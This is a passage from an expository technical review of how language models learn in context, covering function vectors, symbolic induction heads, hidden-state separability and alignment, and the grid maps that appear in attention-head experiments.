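A head's score for symbolic induction correlated strongly with its function-vector score ($r=0.82$) but hardly at all with its score for ordinary induction ($r=0.13$). For these rules, function-vector heads and symbolic induction heads are essentially the same. Because the words are random, a function vector averaged over many prompts can only contain a role such as "the first word", not the answer "pen". For a single prompt, though, the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads also kept some information about the particular words.

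### More examples strengthen the same heads

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* follows these heads as the number of examples grows. The smaller Gemma 2-2B needs more examples than Llama 3 70B. Gemma gets 17% of the ABA prompts right with one example, 93% with four and 99% with ten. As examples were added, mostly the same heads had larger effects, rather than new heads taking over. Between one and ten examples, the effect of the most important symbolic induction head grew about eightfold on ABB prompts. The leading heads also stayed largely the same in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, though their ranking changed more in Qwen.

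The circuit can operate without examples. A prompt containing only "pen map" doesn't indicate which of the two words should come next. The experiment replaced the outputs of seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads with their outputs from ten-example prompts that ended in the same two words. With outputs from an ABA prompt, the model gave the ABA answer 56% of the time, up from 1%. With outputs from an ABB prompt, it gave the ABB answer 73% of the time, up from 8%. When only the retrieval heads were patched, whose outputs could have carried the answer, the model gave the ABA answer 18% of the time.

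Adding a function vector for each rule produced even larger changes. Each vector was the sum of the average outputs of 29 heads, added at layer 12 to a prompt with no examples. The next step was to ablate one group of heads with the vector in place.

| Change to the model | ABA accuracy | ABB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 88.5% |
| Function vector added, symbolic induction heads ablated | 65% | 89% |
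| Function vector added, retrieval heads ablated | 13% | 28.5% |

The function vector can replace the output of the symbolic induction heads completely for ABB and partly for ABA, but it cannot replace the retrieval heads. Without them, the model has the rule but mostly fails to find the word the rule refers to.

The vector reached these accuracies only when scaled to 25 times its natural size. At its natural size, it raised ABA accuracy from 1% to just 2%. At ten times that size, accuracy was 55%, and at a hundred times it was 21.5%. A random vector as large as the successful one had no such effect, so the direction matters, but the model would not normally produce a vector this large. The experiment shows that the later heads *can* act on such a signal. It is weaker evidence that one vector carries the whole rule in an ordinary prompt, where the examples also affect other positions and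 layers.

### What the vector leaves to the later layers

A function vector must change what the layers above it compute, because its effect dropped sharply when it was added in late layers. If it only raised the scores of likely answers, adding it near the top of the network should work at least as well as adding it lower down. The capitals vector does contain some information about likely answers. When Todd and colleagues applied the unembedding directly to it, the top words were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid.

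They also built artificial vectors that matched a function vector's scores for its top 100 words. On bare queries, the artificial vector reached 58.1% accuracy for capitals, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 4.8% for antonyms, compared with 48.2%. When the artificial vector matched the scores of all 50,000 or so words in the vocabulary, accuracy rose to 39.6% for antonyms but fell to 29% for capitals. Two vectors can favour the same words and still affect the later layers differently.

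Some function vectors have parts that can be recombined. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can be asked to copy the first or the last country, or to name its capital. Todd and colleagues made a vector for "capital of the last country" by arithmetic:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}}=v_{\text{last, copy}}+v_{\text{first, capital}}-v_{\text{first, copy}}$$

GPT-J got 60% of the answers right with this vector, compared with 15% with a vector taken from demonstrations of the combined task and 32% with ten ordinary demonstrations. So the vector seems to represent which item to use partly separately from what to do with it. But the same method got only 6% right when the task was to translate the last word into French, compared with 45% with ten demonstrations.

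For the capitals prompt, a task vector can therefore store the relation and some information about what kind of word should follow. It doesn't store "Japan" or the fact that Tokyo is its capital. Attention then has to bring in the country, and later layers have to produce the capital from what the model learned in training. The vector can be small because the model's weights already contain most of what the task requires.

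This division of labour fails when the demonstrations contain facts that are not in the weights, such as the meanings of "foo" and "bar" in Gao and Gao's prompts. A vector that replaced those demonstrations would have to store both labels and the class each belongs to, in a form that later layers could use without the original positions. That may be possible for a few labels, but a longer list of arbitrary pairs would require the vector to store much more, and the blended demonstration in Dong and colleagues' theory would mix up the pairs.

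## What the geometry of the query's hidden state predicts

Unlike a task vector, which has to work for every query, the hidden state at the end of an ordinary prompt only has to produce the right answer to one. If we run a model on many queries and save the last token's hidden state from each run, we get a cloud of points at each layer. In classification, where each answer is one of a few labels, the shape of this cloud limits how many queries the model can get right. Researchers have also tried to use a model's hidden states to predict which classification tasks it can learn.

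### Separability and alignment

In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or negative. The prompt contains labelled reviews, then the query and "Sentiment:". The researchers collected the hidden state $h_i$ at the final colon for each of $n$ queries and considered every way of dividing these points with a flat boundary through the origin.

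A direction $r$ of length one defines such a boundary. It classifies a query as positive if $r\cdot h_i\ge 0$ and as negative otherwise. If $S(r)$ is the share of queries that this rule gets right, the *separability* of the hidden states is the best share that any direction achieves:

$$S^*=\max_r S(r)$$

The model itself uses one particular boundary. At the last layer, it scores "positive" above "negative" when $(u_{\text{pos}}-u_{\text{neg}})\cdot h_i$ is positive, so its direction is the difference between the two unembedding vectors. One boundary cannot do better than the best boundary. The rest of the vocabulary can only lower the accuracy further, because a query counts as wrong if some third token gets the highest score. This proves the theorem of Yang and colleagues:

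$$\text{accuracy}\le S^*$$

The two sides are equal if the hidden states meet two conditions, which together make up *alignment*:

- *Output alignment*: for every query, one of the two labels scores higher than all other tokens.
- *Directional alignment*: the difference between the labels' unembedding vectors points in a direction that achieves $S^*$.

Many neighbouring directions classify a finite set of queries identically, so the label difference does not have to match one exact direction. A similar bound for more than two labels uses the separability of each pair. It is looser because a query that fails only one of its pairwise comparisons is still misclassified.

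A two-dimensional example shows how separability and alignment can differ. Let $u_{\text{pos}}=(1,0)$ and $u_{\text{neg}}=(-1,0)$, so the choice between the labels depends only on the sign of the first coordinate.

| Correct label | Hidden state at an earlier layer | Hidden state at a later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Positive | (−2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Negative | (2, −1) | (−1, −1) |
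| Negative | (−1, −1) | (−4, −1) |

At the earlier layer, the sign of the second coordinate separates the labels perfectly, so $S^*$ is 100%. But the unembedding doesn't use that coordinate, and the model classifies only the first and last queries correctly. The layers in between add three times the second coordinate to the first. Separability stays at 100%, while accuracy rises from 50% to 100% because the separation now lies along the direction the unembedding uses.

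If we add a third token, "great", with the unembedding vector $(0,5)$, it scores 5 on both positive queries at the later layer. "Positive" scores only 4 and 1, so the model predicts "great" for both. Accuracy falls back to 50%, although the model still ranks the two labels correctly for every query.

The theorem follows almost directly from how a transformer selects its output, so experiments cannot contradict it, but they can show whether a model fails because its hidden states are not separable or not aligned.

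### Separation first, alignment later

Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on half of the hidden states and used its accuracy on the other half as a *separability score*, since nobody can try every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. To measure output alignment at a middle layer, they applied the unembedding to that layer's hidden states and counted the correct answers. Their measures of directional alignment included the share of the hidden states' variance that lies along the label difference.

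Yang and colleagues report mainly on the 80-layer Llama 2 70B, with eight demonstrations and six datasets. In the early layers, separability rose quickly while directional alignment stayed low. Separability then levelled off, and all measures of directional alignment rose sharply. Six other models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same two phases. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) also reports early separation and late alignment on three datasets, two of which Yang and colleagues also used.

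The second phase begins at different depths for different tasks. Yang and colleagues applied the unembedding to the directions along which the hidden states varied most. A label word appeared among the top tokens at layer 21 for film reviews, but not until layer 52 for a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective.

The number of directions that the hidden states occupy changes too. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th principal component, the *effective dimension* is

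$$\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}$$

The effective dimension is 3 for three equal variances and about 1.2 for variances of 9 and 1. With demonstrations, the effective dimension rose through the early layers and fell once alignment began to improve, whereas it only rose without them.

Demonstrations raised accuracy by about 80 percentage points but only slightly raised the separability score. Without demonstrations, Llama 2 therefore already distinguishes good reviews from bad ones but lacks alignment. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 also barely changed separability but steadily improved alignment. Choosing demonstrations that resembled the query improved alignment too.

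Llama 3 8B got 76.2% of answers right with eight demonstrations and 0.3% without any, but much of this gain must come from learning which words count as answers. Choosing at random among the valid labels would give about 39% on these six datasets, so a model that scores 0.3% is producing other words, like "great" in the sketch, rather than confusing "positive" with "negative". The demonstrations also improve directional alignment, so they do more than teach the model which labels are valid. Still, a comparison restricted to the valid labels would show a much smaller gain in accuracy.

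Yang and colleagues also replaced the labels with symbols. In one task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The labels "true", "maybe" and "false" became "@", "#" and "!". The word "False" still appeared among the top tokens at layer 24, about where label words appear with normal labels. The symbols appeared only at layer 45 and competed with the words up to the last layers. The model may compute the familiar answer first and then translate it into a symbol, but this order does not prove that the later step uses the earlier one.

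One intervention supports the idea that the later layers remove irrelevant variation. At a given layer, Yang and colleagues kept only the ten directions along which the hidden states varied most and applied the unembedding. In layers soon after the start of the second phase, this raised accuracy by more than 10%. A single direction was sometimes enough for tasks with two labels, but one or two were too few for a task with six. Finding these directions requires a collection of queries, but the model processes each query separately, so it must reduce the variation in some other way.

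High separability can also be misleading. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe distinguished three types of reasoning problem with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of a language model. Differences in prompt format accounted for all of the probe's success, and the model did not reason differently about the three types. Yang and colleagues used one template for all the queries in a dataset, so the template cannot explain their result. But a probe could still rely on words that tend to occur with a label, even if the model doesn't use them to answer.

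### Which heads change the geometry

To connect the geometry to attention, Yang and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the 10% of heads that behaved most like previous-token heads. They did the same for induction heads, and for an equal number of random heads from neither group.

| Heads ablated in Llama 2 70B | Accuracy | Main effect on the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | – |
| Random | 79.13% | Very little |
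| Previous-token | 33.11% | Lower separability |
| Induction | 2.50% | Lower alignment |

On prompts without demonstrations, removing induction heads had practically no effect, as expected if they fetch information from the demonstrations. Removing previous-token heads still lowered both separability and alignment, so these heads help the model process the query itself. Part of the drop to 33% is therefore probably unrelated to learning from examples.

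The 2.5% figure doesn't necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding that large models hardly need induction heads for few-shot tasks, because the two studies chose which heads to ablate differently. Yin and Steinhardt spared the function-vector heads, whereas Yang and colleagues counted a head as an induction head if it attended strongly from the final colon to the labels of the demonstrations. Function-vector heads and Gao and Gao's reader heads attend to the same places, so Yang and colleagues' ablation probably removed many of them too. Their result shows that the model needs heads that read the labels, but it doesn't show that those heads work by induction in the narrower sense.

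In another test, the model had to name a famous person's profession, and none of the four demonstrations had the correct profession as its label. Removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, the reverse of the usual result. Induction heads still affected alignment, but they evidently contribute most when they can copy the correct label from a demonstration.

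This also suggests why a task vector can work in classification. When Yang and colleagues added the average outputs of the induction heads to layer 30 on prompts without demonstrations, accuracy rose considerably. The model could already separate the queries, so the added vector may have helped mainly by moving their hidden states towards the label words.

### Producing a label and choosing the right one

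Let $s$ be the average score of the labels "positive" and "negative", and let $d$ be half the difference between their scores, so that "positive" scores $s+d$ and "negative" scores $s-d$. If $s$ is too low, some other word may score higher than both. Otherwise, the sign of $d$ determines which label the model predicts.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that specialise in one part or the other. They use *task recognition* to mean identifying the set of possible labels, and *task learning* to mean finding out which label belongs to which input. Let $a$ be a head's output at the last token, and $P$ the projection onto the subspace spanned by the labels' unembedding vectors. The two scores are

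$$\text{recognition}=\lVert Pa\rVert,\qquad \text{learning}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{y\neq y^*}\; a\cdot(u_{y^*}-u_y)}{\lVert Pa\rVert}$$

where $y^*$ is the correct label and the mean runs over the incorrect ones. A *task-recognition head* writes a lot into the subspace of the labels. A *task-learning head* has an output whose part in that subspace favours the correct label over the others.

The researchers removed the top 3% of task-recognition heads and of task-learning heads from Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over seven datasets. Besides accuracy, they measured how often the model answered with any valid label, correct or not. Without the task-recognition heads, this share fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Without the task-learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30% but the share of valid labels fell by only about 10%, so the model still answered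 with labels but often chose the wrong one.

Two changes to the prompt produced a similar division:

- When the letters of the demonstrations' texts were in random order, there was no relation between text and label to learn. Removing task-learning heads then made almost no difference, while removing task-recognition heads was still very damaging.
- When arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1" replaced the labels, removing the original task-recognition heads mattered much less. Removing task-learning heads still lowered accuracy.

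The task-recognition heads were more similar across datasets than the task-learning heads, which is a little surprising because the datasets have different label words. Some task-recognition heads may be general and others tied to particular words.

Yang, Cho and Inoue again identified induction heads by their attention to the demonstrations' labels. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked in about the top 20% for task recognition, but only around the middle for task learning, as randomly chosen heads would. Removing them mostly stops the model from answering with a label, which fits the 2.5% accuracy in the earlier ablation.

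This result is partly built into the method, because the scores select heads that write directly towards the label words, and removing such heads is bound to change the labels' scores. A head that performs an essential earlier step, such as writing the class of a demonstration into its label's hidden state, may score low on both measures. The recognition score also ignores signs, so a head that lowers every label's score could rank highly.

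The name "task learning" may also overstate what these heads do. They attend mostly to the query, while task-recognition heads attend more to the demonstrations' labels. For film reviews, training has already taught the model to associate praise with "positive", so a head could choose the right label without learning anything from the examples. The test with arbitrary labels is better evidence of task learning, because only the prompt defines "0" and "1". But other heads may have brought that information to the query first.

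In classification, adding the outputs of task-recognition heads to a prompt without demonstrations raised accuracy to about the level of in-context learning, while adding those of task-learning heads helped less. When the task was instead to write a short positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of answers, adding the outputs of task-learning heads led to higher ratings from a language model that judged the reviews.

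### Tasks made from the model's own geometry

All of these measurements describe hidden states while the model is doing the task. A stronger test of the static view is to measure the geometry beforehand and predict which tasks the model will be able to learn. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, did this with labels that they derived from the model's own hidden states:

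1. Run the model on each sentence without demonstrations, and average the hidden states over the sentence's tokens at a chosen layer.
2. Find the principal components of these vectors. PC1 is the direction along which the sentences vary most, and PC512 is one along which they vary very little.
3. Choose one component and label each sentence 1 or 0, depending on which side of the average it lies along that direction.
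4. Give the model a sequence of labelled sentences and ask for the label of the next one.

Such a label need not correspond to any familiar category. For comparison, the researchers also used the direction that best predicted the dataset's ordinary labels, such as whether a statement about everyday morality is right or wrong. The prompts described the label as a score of the model's "neural activation" but did not explain how it was computed. Each prompt could contain up to 500 sentences. The researchers ran every sequence again with 0 and 1 swapped, so a general preference for one digit could not help.

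The experiments covered eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and took labels from five layers in each. Accuracy rose with the number of examples but depended strongly on the direction. The models learned labels based on PC1, PC2, PC4 and PC8 faster and more accurately than labels based on PC32, PC128 and PC512. The direction for the ordinary labels was also among the easy ones to learn. One of the Qwen models showed the same pattern on five datasets.

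Separability, as Yang and colleagues define it, cannot explain this difference. Each sentence is labeled by which side of a flat boundary its vector lies on, so at the layer that supplied the labels, a linear rule classifies every sentence perfectly for both PC1 and PC512. The tasks differ in how much of the variation between sentences lies along the relevant direction, and thus in how hard that direction is to find from examples.

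Xiong and colleagues then measured how the geometry changed as the model read more examples. They treated the sentences with each label as a cloud of points in the final layer and computed four quantities. *Capacity* is high if a randomly chosen boundary needs little adjustment to put a whole cloud on one side. *Radius* and *dimension* describe how widely a cloud spreads and in how many directions. The *signal-to-noise ratio* compares the distance between the clouds with the spread within them. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) instead measures how straight a path the hidden states follow from token to token.

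For the easy directions, capacity and the signal-to-noise ratio rose with more examples, while radius and dimension fell. These quantities changed little for the hard directions. The table shows how each quantity correlated with accuracy.

| Quantity in the final layer | Eight models, one dataset | One model, five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Dimension | −0.87 | −0.58 |
| Radius | −0.78 | −0.55 |
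| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.71 | 0.34 |

A correlation of −0.87 means that dimension accounts for about three quarters of the variation in accuracy. Across datasets, the correlation is −0.58, so dimension accounts for only about a third. Each data point was one combination of model, direction, layer and number of examples. Accuracy and geometry both improve with more examples, so pooling all the combinations produces some correlation even if neither affects the other.

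### A learner that compares averages

Xiong and colleagues also applied six simple learning rules to the model's final-layer vectors to see which gave answers most like the model's. One rule copies the label of the most similar earlier sentence, another compares the new sentence with all earlier ones, and a third adjusts a linear classifier after every mistake. The best match was a *prototype learner*, which averages the vectors seen so far for each label and chooses the label whose average is nearer to the new sentence's vector.

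This rule is closely related to the linear attention layer of von Oswald and colleagues. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the two averages and $z$ the vector of the new sentence. The learner answers 1 if $z$ is closer to $m_1$, which means that the following quantity is positive:

$$\lVert z-m_0\rVert^2-\lVert z-m_1\rVert^2=2\,z\cdot(m_1-m_0)+\lVert m_0\rVert^2-\lVert m_1\rVert^2$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $z$. With labels $y_i=\pm1$ and $n$ examples of each, $n\,(m_1-m_0)=\sum_i y_i z_i$. The prototype learner therefore computes, up to a constant, $\sum_i y_i\,(z_i\cdot z)$, the same similarity-weighted sum that one step of gradient descent gives.

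A short calculation shows why such a learner would have trouble with PC512. Suppose the vectors follow a normal distribution with variance $\lambda_j$ along component $j$, and component $k$ determines the labels. Along component $k$, the two averages lie about $1.6\sqrt{\lambda_k}$ apart. Along every other component they should coincide, but with $n$ examples per label, chance leaves a gap with variance $2\lambda_j/n$. For a typical new sentence, the ratio of the useful part of the dot product to the accidental part is roughly

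$$\frac{1.6\,\lambda_k}{\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}\sum_{j\neq k}\lambda_j^2}}$$

If $\lambda_k$ is ten times smaller, the learner needs about a hundred times as many examples to reach the same ratio. With at most 500 sentences in a prompt, it will make little progress on the weakest components.

The difficulty comes from the learning rule as much as from the geometry. The best linear attention layer in Ahn and colleagues' analysis gives less weight to directions along which inputs vary a lot, which would reduce the accidental part. Xiong and colleagues found that more flexible linear learners, using the same final-layer vectors, could get more answers right than the language models did, so the vectors contained information about the labels that the models did not use.

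The fit does not show that the models compute two averages. The prototype learner fit best of six candidates, but a rule outside that list might fit better. The learner also used vectors from the final layer, which the model had already changed in response to the earlier examples. If attention has separated the two groups of vectors by that layer, comparing their averages will work well however the model makes its predictions.

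### Predicting difficulty and explaining success

The geometry of the final layer explains little about how the model reaches its answer. For Yang and colleagues' hidden states, output alignment at the last layer is the same as accuracy. The connection is less direct in Xiong and colleagues' experiment, because their vectors are averages over several tokens, while the label comes from the position right after "Score:". But no attention head comes after the final layer, so the model cannot use the final-layer vectors of earlier tokens to choose the label. Those vectors and the label both result from computation in lower layers, so we should expect some correlation between them.

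Predicting difficulty from hidden states computed without any demonstrations is more impressive, because the order of the principal components was fixed before the model saw any labels and still predicted which labels it would learn. The prompts for PC8 and PC128 have the same format and the same sentences, and none of the attention-based accounts in the previous sections predicts that PC8 should be easier to learn.

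It is less clear that variance itself makes a direction easy. The leading components may reflect properties, such as a sentence's topic or length, that models pick up readily for other reasons. A sentence's hidden states also change when it is part of a long prompt, which could obscure the small differences along PC512 more than the large ones along PC1. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the variance along one direction without changing what that direction represents.

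Reading a hidden state can be useful even if nobody knows how the model arrived at it. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from complete accounts of models' mechanisms to work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as monitoring internal activations directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a tool that translates a hidden state into a plain-language description.

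The measurements by Yang and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues don't show how the model computed a particular query's hidden state. The hidden states could be equally separable and well aligned whether the model copied "positive" from the most similar demonstration or applied a task vector built from all of them. The ablations show that the heads that read the labels are necessary, but they remove those heads' contributions from all demonstrations at once. To tell the two mechanisms apart, we would have to patch the connections from one demonstration at a time.

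## How a map of the context appears in hidden states

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, found that when a language model reads a long sequence of words generated by a walk on a grid it isn't shown, its hidden states come to form the same grid. They concluded, in line with the static-geometry view, that the model reorganises its hidden states into a map that allows it to do the task. A later reproduction gives the opposite explanation, based on token interaction, and attributes both the map and the correct predictions to attention heads that copy information from earlier positions.

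### Walking on a grid of words

Park and colleagues call the task *graph tracing*. They placed 16 unrelated words, among them "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid. Each prompt is a random walk that starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour above, below, left or right. This gives a list such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", up to 1,400 tokens long. The model receives only the list and has to continue it with a neighbour of the last word.

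Accuracy is the total probability that the model gives to valid next words. If the neighbours of "apple" are "bird" and "house", a model scores 100% whether it splits the probability evenly between them or gives it all to "bird", so a high score doesn't require knowing every neighbour. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 19%, since a word has three neighbours on average.

To look for a map, Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states at a chosen layer over the last 50 tokens of the walk, then applied PCA to the averages. At layer 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the 16 points gradually took on the shape of the grid as the walk got longer. Rings and hexagonal lattices appeared in the same way. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides. Their averages were close together at layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer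 26.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues found such maps in four other open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters (*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, 2026). Some maps formed early, then deteriorated as the prompt grew.

### The energy of a map

Park and colleagues measured how well the averages fit the graph with the *Dirichlet energy*:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

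Here $h_i$ is the average hidden state of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when the hidden states of neighbours are close together. Suppose three words form a line, apple–bird–car, and each hidden state is a single number. The values 0, 1 and 2 give an energy of 4, and the values 0, 2 and 1 give an energy of 10. The sum counts each pair of neighbours twice.

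The energy would also be zero if all words had the same hidden state, and it shrinks if all distances shrink. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement after standardising the hidden states and got similar but noisier results. Lepori and colleagues instead divide the energy by the sum of the squared distances between all pairs of words.

In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues inferred that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions, and that the reorganisation "allows the model to perform well". The timing is compatible with this claim but doesn't establish it, because another process could affect the averages first and the predictions later.

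The energy also doesn't always fall as the structure becomes clearer in a PCA plot. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used a version of the energy that corrects for the overall spread of the hidden states. For a ring of 16 words, it rose from 0.785 with a short prompt to 0.828 with 1,400 tokens, although the ring had become much clearer in the plot. Both values are below the 1.07 expected for equally distant vectors, so neighbours were somewhat close at both prompt lengths.

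### Is it just memory?

A model could also do the task by repeating neighbours it has already seen. Park and colleagues compared Llama with an ideal version of this strategy, which scores 100% if the current word has appeared before and 0% otherwise. With $n$ words and a context of $l$ tokens, they estimated its accuracy as

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$$

For 25 words, this gives 64% after 25 tokens, 87% after 50 and 98% after 100. A stricter version requires the word to have appeared twice. Llama's accuracy followed neither curve. It rose slowly at first and then much faster, so Park and colleagues concluded that memorisation could not explain it.

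The comparison rules out perfect recall after one or two appearances, but real attention heads may recall less reliably. The reader heads that Gao and Gao studied were far more reliable with six demonstrations per class than with one. On hexagonal lattices, Llama generally did worse than both ideal strategies. Park and colleagues took this as a possible sign of a different process, but a copying mechanism that needs several repetitions would also do worse than these strategies.

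### When the words already have an order

Models already represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a new order on a ring and gave the model random pairs of neighbouring days. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, where the energy fell.

The model's predictions first followed the calendar, soon stopped doing so, and then gradually switched to the new ring. The usual plot of the first two components would not have shown the map of this ring. A map therefore doesn't have to be the most prominent feature of the hidden states for the model to do the task well.

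### Removing the heads that copy

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the grid experiment and proposed a simpler explanation. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be a neighbour of "apple". An induction circuit predicts that what followed a word before will follow it again, so it always predicts a valid step, even without a representation of the grid.

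Arditi ranked all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B twice, first by how strongly they behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens, and then by how strongly they behaved like previous-token heads. Arditi then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero. The accuracies in the table are approximate averages over 16 walks.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
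| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | – |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Still visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 | – |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Breaks up |

Without the induction heads, accuracy still rose as the walk got longer. Without the previous-token heads, it levelled off.

In the fourth row, the grid remains while accuracy falls by more than half, so a clear map is not enough for good predictions. Good predictions might still require the map, though. Removing the previous-token heads damages both the map and the predictions. This could be because induction heads use the map, or because the map and the predictions depend separately on the previous-token heads.

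Some evidence suggests that models can do more than copy exact pairs. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* describes a grid on which each of the 16 places has four related words, such as four animals or four foods. At every step, the prompt shows one of a place's four words at random. Some pairs of words from neighbouring places never occurred in the prompt. When tested on these pairs, Gemma-2-27B still gave higher scores to words from neighbouring places than to other words, though the difference was smaller than for pairs that could occur.

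Copying an exact earlier pair can't explain this, but matching similar words might. Even if "bread" never followed "cat", it probably followed "dog". A head that treats "cat" and "dog" as similar, as Olsson and colleagues suggested some induction heads do, could use that pair to predict "bread" after "cat" without a map.

The same paper also tested ordinary walks on a six-by-six grid. Showing the model the five-word test walk earlier in the prompt barely improved its predictions, and the paper presents this as evidence against pure copying. However, that grid allows only 120 different steps, so a walk of 1,024 tokens already contains each one eight or nine times on average, and one more repetition would hardly help a copying circuit.

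### Mixing neighbours on a ring of six words

Arditi also explained how copying could produce the map. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each hidden state, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour of the current one. Averaging the hidden states over many occurrences of "math" therefore gives a vector for "math" plus something like the average of its neighbours' vectors.

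To test this idea, Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector with 4,096 entries and added the mean of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. PCA found no structure in the original vectors, but a clear grid after this single step.

With a ring of six words, we can do the calculation by hand. Random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so we can treat them as exactly perpendicular and give each a length of one. All pairs of words then start 1.41 apart. After mixing, adjacent words are 1 apart, words two steps apart are 1.58 apart, and opposite words are 1.73 apart.

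PCA describes the six vectors through patterns, each of which assigns one number to every word on the ring. One pattern is constant, and PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The other five are waves. Mixing adds the mean of the two neighbouring values to each value, which simply multiplies a wave by a fixed factor:

| Pattern around the ring | Mean of the two neighbours | Factor | Variance after mixing |
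|---|---|---|---|
| One wave: 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 | Half the word's own value | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| The same wave, shifted | Half the word's own value | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Two waves: 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1, −0.5, −0.5 | Minus half its own value | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The same two waves, shifted | Minus half its own value | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Alternating: 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | Minus its own value | 0 | 0 |

Before mixing, each of the five patterns has a variance of 1, so any two account for 40% of the total. After mixing, the first two account for 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. These two also give the horizontal and vertical coordinates of points on a circle, so the PCA plot shows the six words in the order of the ring.

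The Dirichlet energy also falls, from 0.4 to 0.2 under Lepori and colleagues' definition, which divides it by the sum over all pairs. A single round of copying therefore produces both effects that Park and colleagues observed.

They proposed instead that the model searches for an arrangement with low energy. They proved that if hidden states minimise the energy without collapsing, the states' first principal components are the patterns that change most slowly from neighbour to neighbour, like the single waves in the table. The real components matched these patterns well, with cosine similarities of about 0.95 for the grid, 0.94 and 0.93 for a ring, and 0.75 for a hexagonal lattice. But neighbour mixing favours the same slow patterns, so the match is not evidence that the model minimises the energy.

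Neighbour mixing may also explain the result with the days of the week. Suppose the new ring links every second day: Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. Because the prompt lists random pairs, only the second word of each pair follows a neighbour, so the mixing is half as strong on average. It multiplies the size of the slow wave on the new ring by 1.31 and the size of the calendar circle by 0.89. The new ring's variance therefore grows by a factor of about 2.2 relative to the calendar circle's. If the calendar circle starts with more than 2.2 times as much variance as the new ring, it still occupies the first two components, and the new ring appears in later components.

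### What one round of mixing leaves out

Arditi points out that a real head multiplies a hidden state by $W_OW_V$ rather than copying it unchanged. In this model, that matrix can pass on at most 128 of 4,096 dimensions. If the copied vectors end up in directions unrelated to the originals, the alternating pattern has a variance of 2, while the four waves have 1.25 each. The alternating pattern is then the largest component, and it separates every word from both its neighbours. Words two steps apart are now closest, since they share a neighbour, and the ring disappears from the plot.

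Let $\alpha$ be the cosine similarity between a copied vector and its original, and suppose copying preserves length. The variances are then $1.25+\alpha$ for the single waves, $1.25-\alpha$ for the double waves and $2-2\alpha$ for the alternating pattern. The ring fills the first two components only if $\alpha > 0.25$. A square grid has a similar pattern, alternating like the colours of a chessboard, so neighbour mixing can explain Arditi's picture only if the copied information keeps some of its original direction.

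Some evidence suggests that it does. Arditi plotted individual hidden states, instead of averages, using the same two components. The states for "math" after "plane" tended to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane", and those for "math" after "egg" tended to lie between the averages for "math" and "egg".

The map's late appearance is harder to explain. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. The averages cover only the last 50 tokens in Park and colleagues' experiments and the last 200 in Arditi's, so a longer prompt doesn't add occurrences to them. If mixing with the preceding word were the whole explanation, the map should be about as clear after 200 tokens as after 1,400. But in Kowalyshyn and colleagues' experiment, the ring was only partly visible after 200 tokens.

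The words' ordinary meanings might hide the map at first, as calendar order does when the words are days of the week. For the map to appear later, something would have to weaken those meanings or strengthen the map as the prompt grows. A head that always copies the preceding word with the same strength doesn't produce either change.

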